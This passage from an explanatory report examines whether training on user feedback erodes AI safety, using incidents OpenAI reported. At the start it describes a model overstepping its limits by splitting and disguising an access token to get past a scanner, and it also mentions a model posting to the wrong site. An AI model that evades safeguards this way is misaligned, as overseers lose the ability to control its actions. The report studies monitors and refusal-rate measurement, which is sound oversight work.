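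In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when it ran its program, so the scanner never detected the whole token. Each step might have passed a check of individual actions, but together they were plainly an attempt to get around the scanner.

OpenAI built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. Researchers tested the monitor by recreating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were minor. It then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious evasion.

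OpenAI also found that better results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use. By contrast, the standard tests that Williams and colleagues tried mostly missed the harm their training had caused. Tests built from actual use are more likely to resemble the situations in which a model fails. But OpenAI gives no figures for the improvement, and it changed training and monitoring at the same time, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

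This approach avoids rewarding the model for pleasing people, because the company uses the incidents to define unacceptable behaviour. But it depends on someone noticing the incident. OpenAI's staff could see that the model had posted to the wrong site, whereas satisfied users rarely report harmful answers. To build tests for whether a model has stopped refusing harmful requests, a developer would therefore need to search conversations that users were happy with, for example by using a classifier to flag harmful answers for review.

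OpenAI's account also concerns a small group of employees, whom it could ask what had happened. A consumer chatbot produces far more conversations, and privacy rules may limit who can read them. Incident-based tests may therefore be easier to build for agents, whose actions leave clear records, than for harmful advice that takes effect after the chat ends.

### The missing refusal rates

No major developer appears to publish how often a live model refuses harmful and harmless requests immediately before and after an update trained on user feedback, which would answer the question most directly. Meta's experiment with heart reactions comes closest, but Meta gives no rates for the starting model. Cursor reports no refusal rates for Composer.

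Comparing the safety results of successive models is a poor way to tell whether learning from user feedback erodes safety training. OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. If it refused fewer harmful requests than GPT-5.6, the cause could be its pretraining, its safety training, user feedback or a deliberate change in policy.

Outsiders can collect some of this evidence by sending the same harmful and harmless requests to a chatbot every week. If the chatbot suddenly refused fewer of the harmful ones, that would show the product had become less cautious. But the company might have edited the system prompt or adjusted a classifier without retraining the model. Testing through the API avoids some of these problems, though the version there may differ from the one in the consumer app. Either way, the tester wouldn't know whether the update had used any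 feedback.

Only the developer has the data and the earlier checkpoint needed to repeat an update without user feedback and compare the two versions. It could publish both refusal rates and the harmfulness rate for the starting model and the two updated versions, along with the number of prompts and the judge it used, without releasing any user's conversation. A sycophancy test on sincere requests for advice would show whether the feedback had made the model more flattering, even if its refusals had stayed the same.
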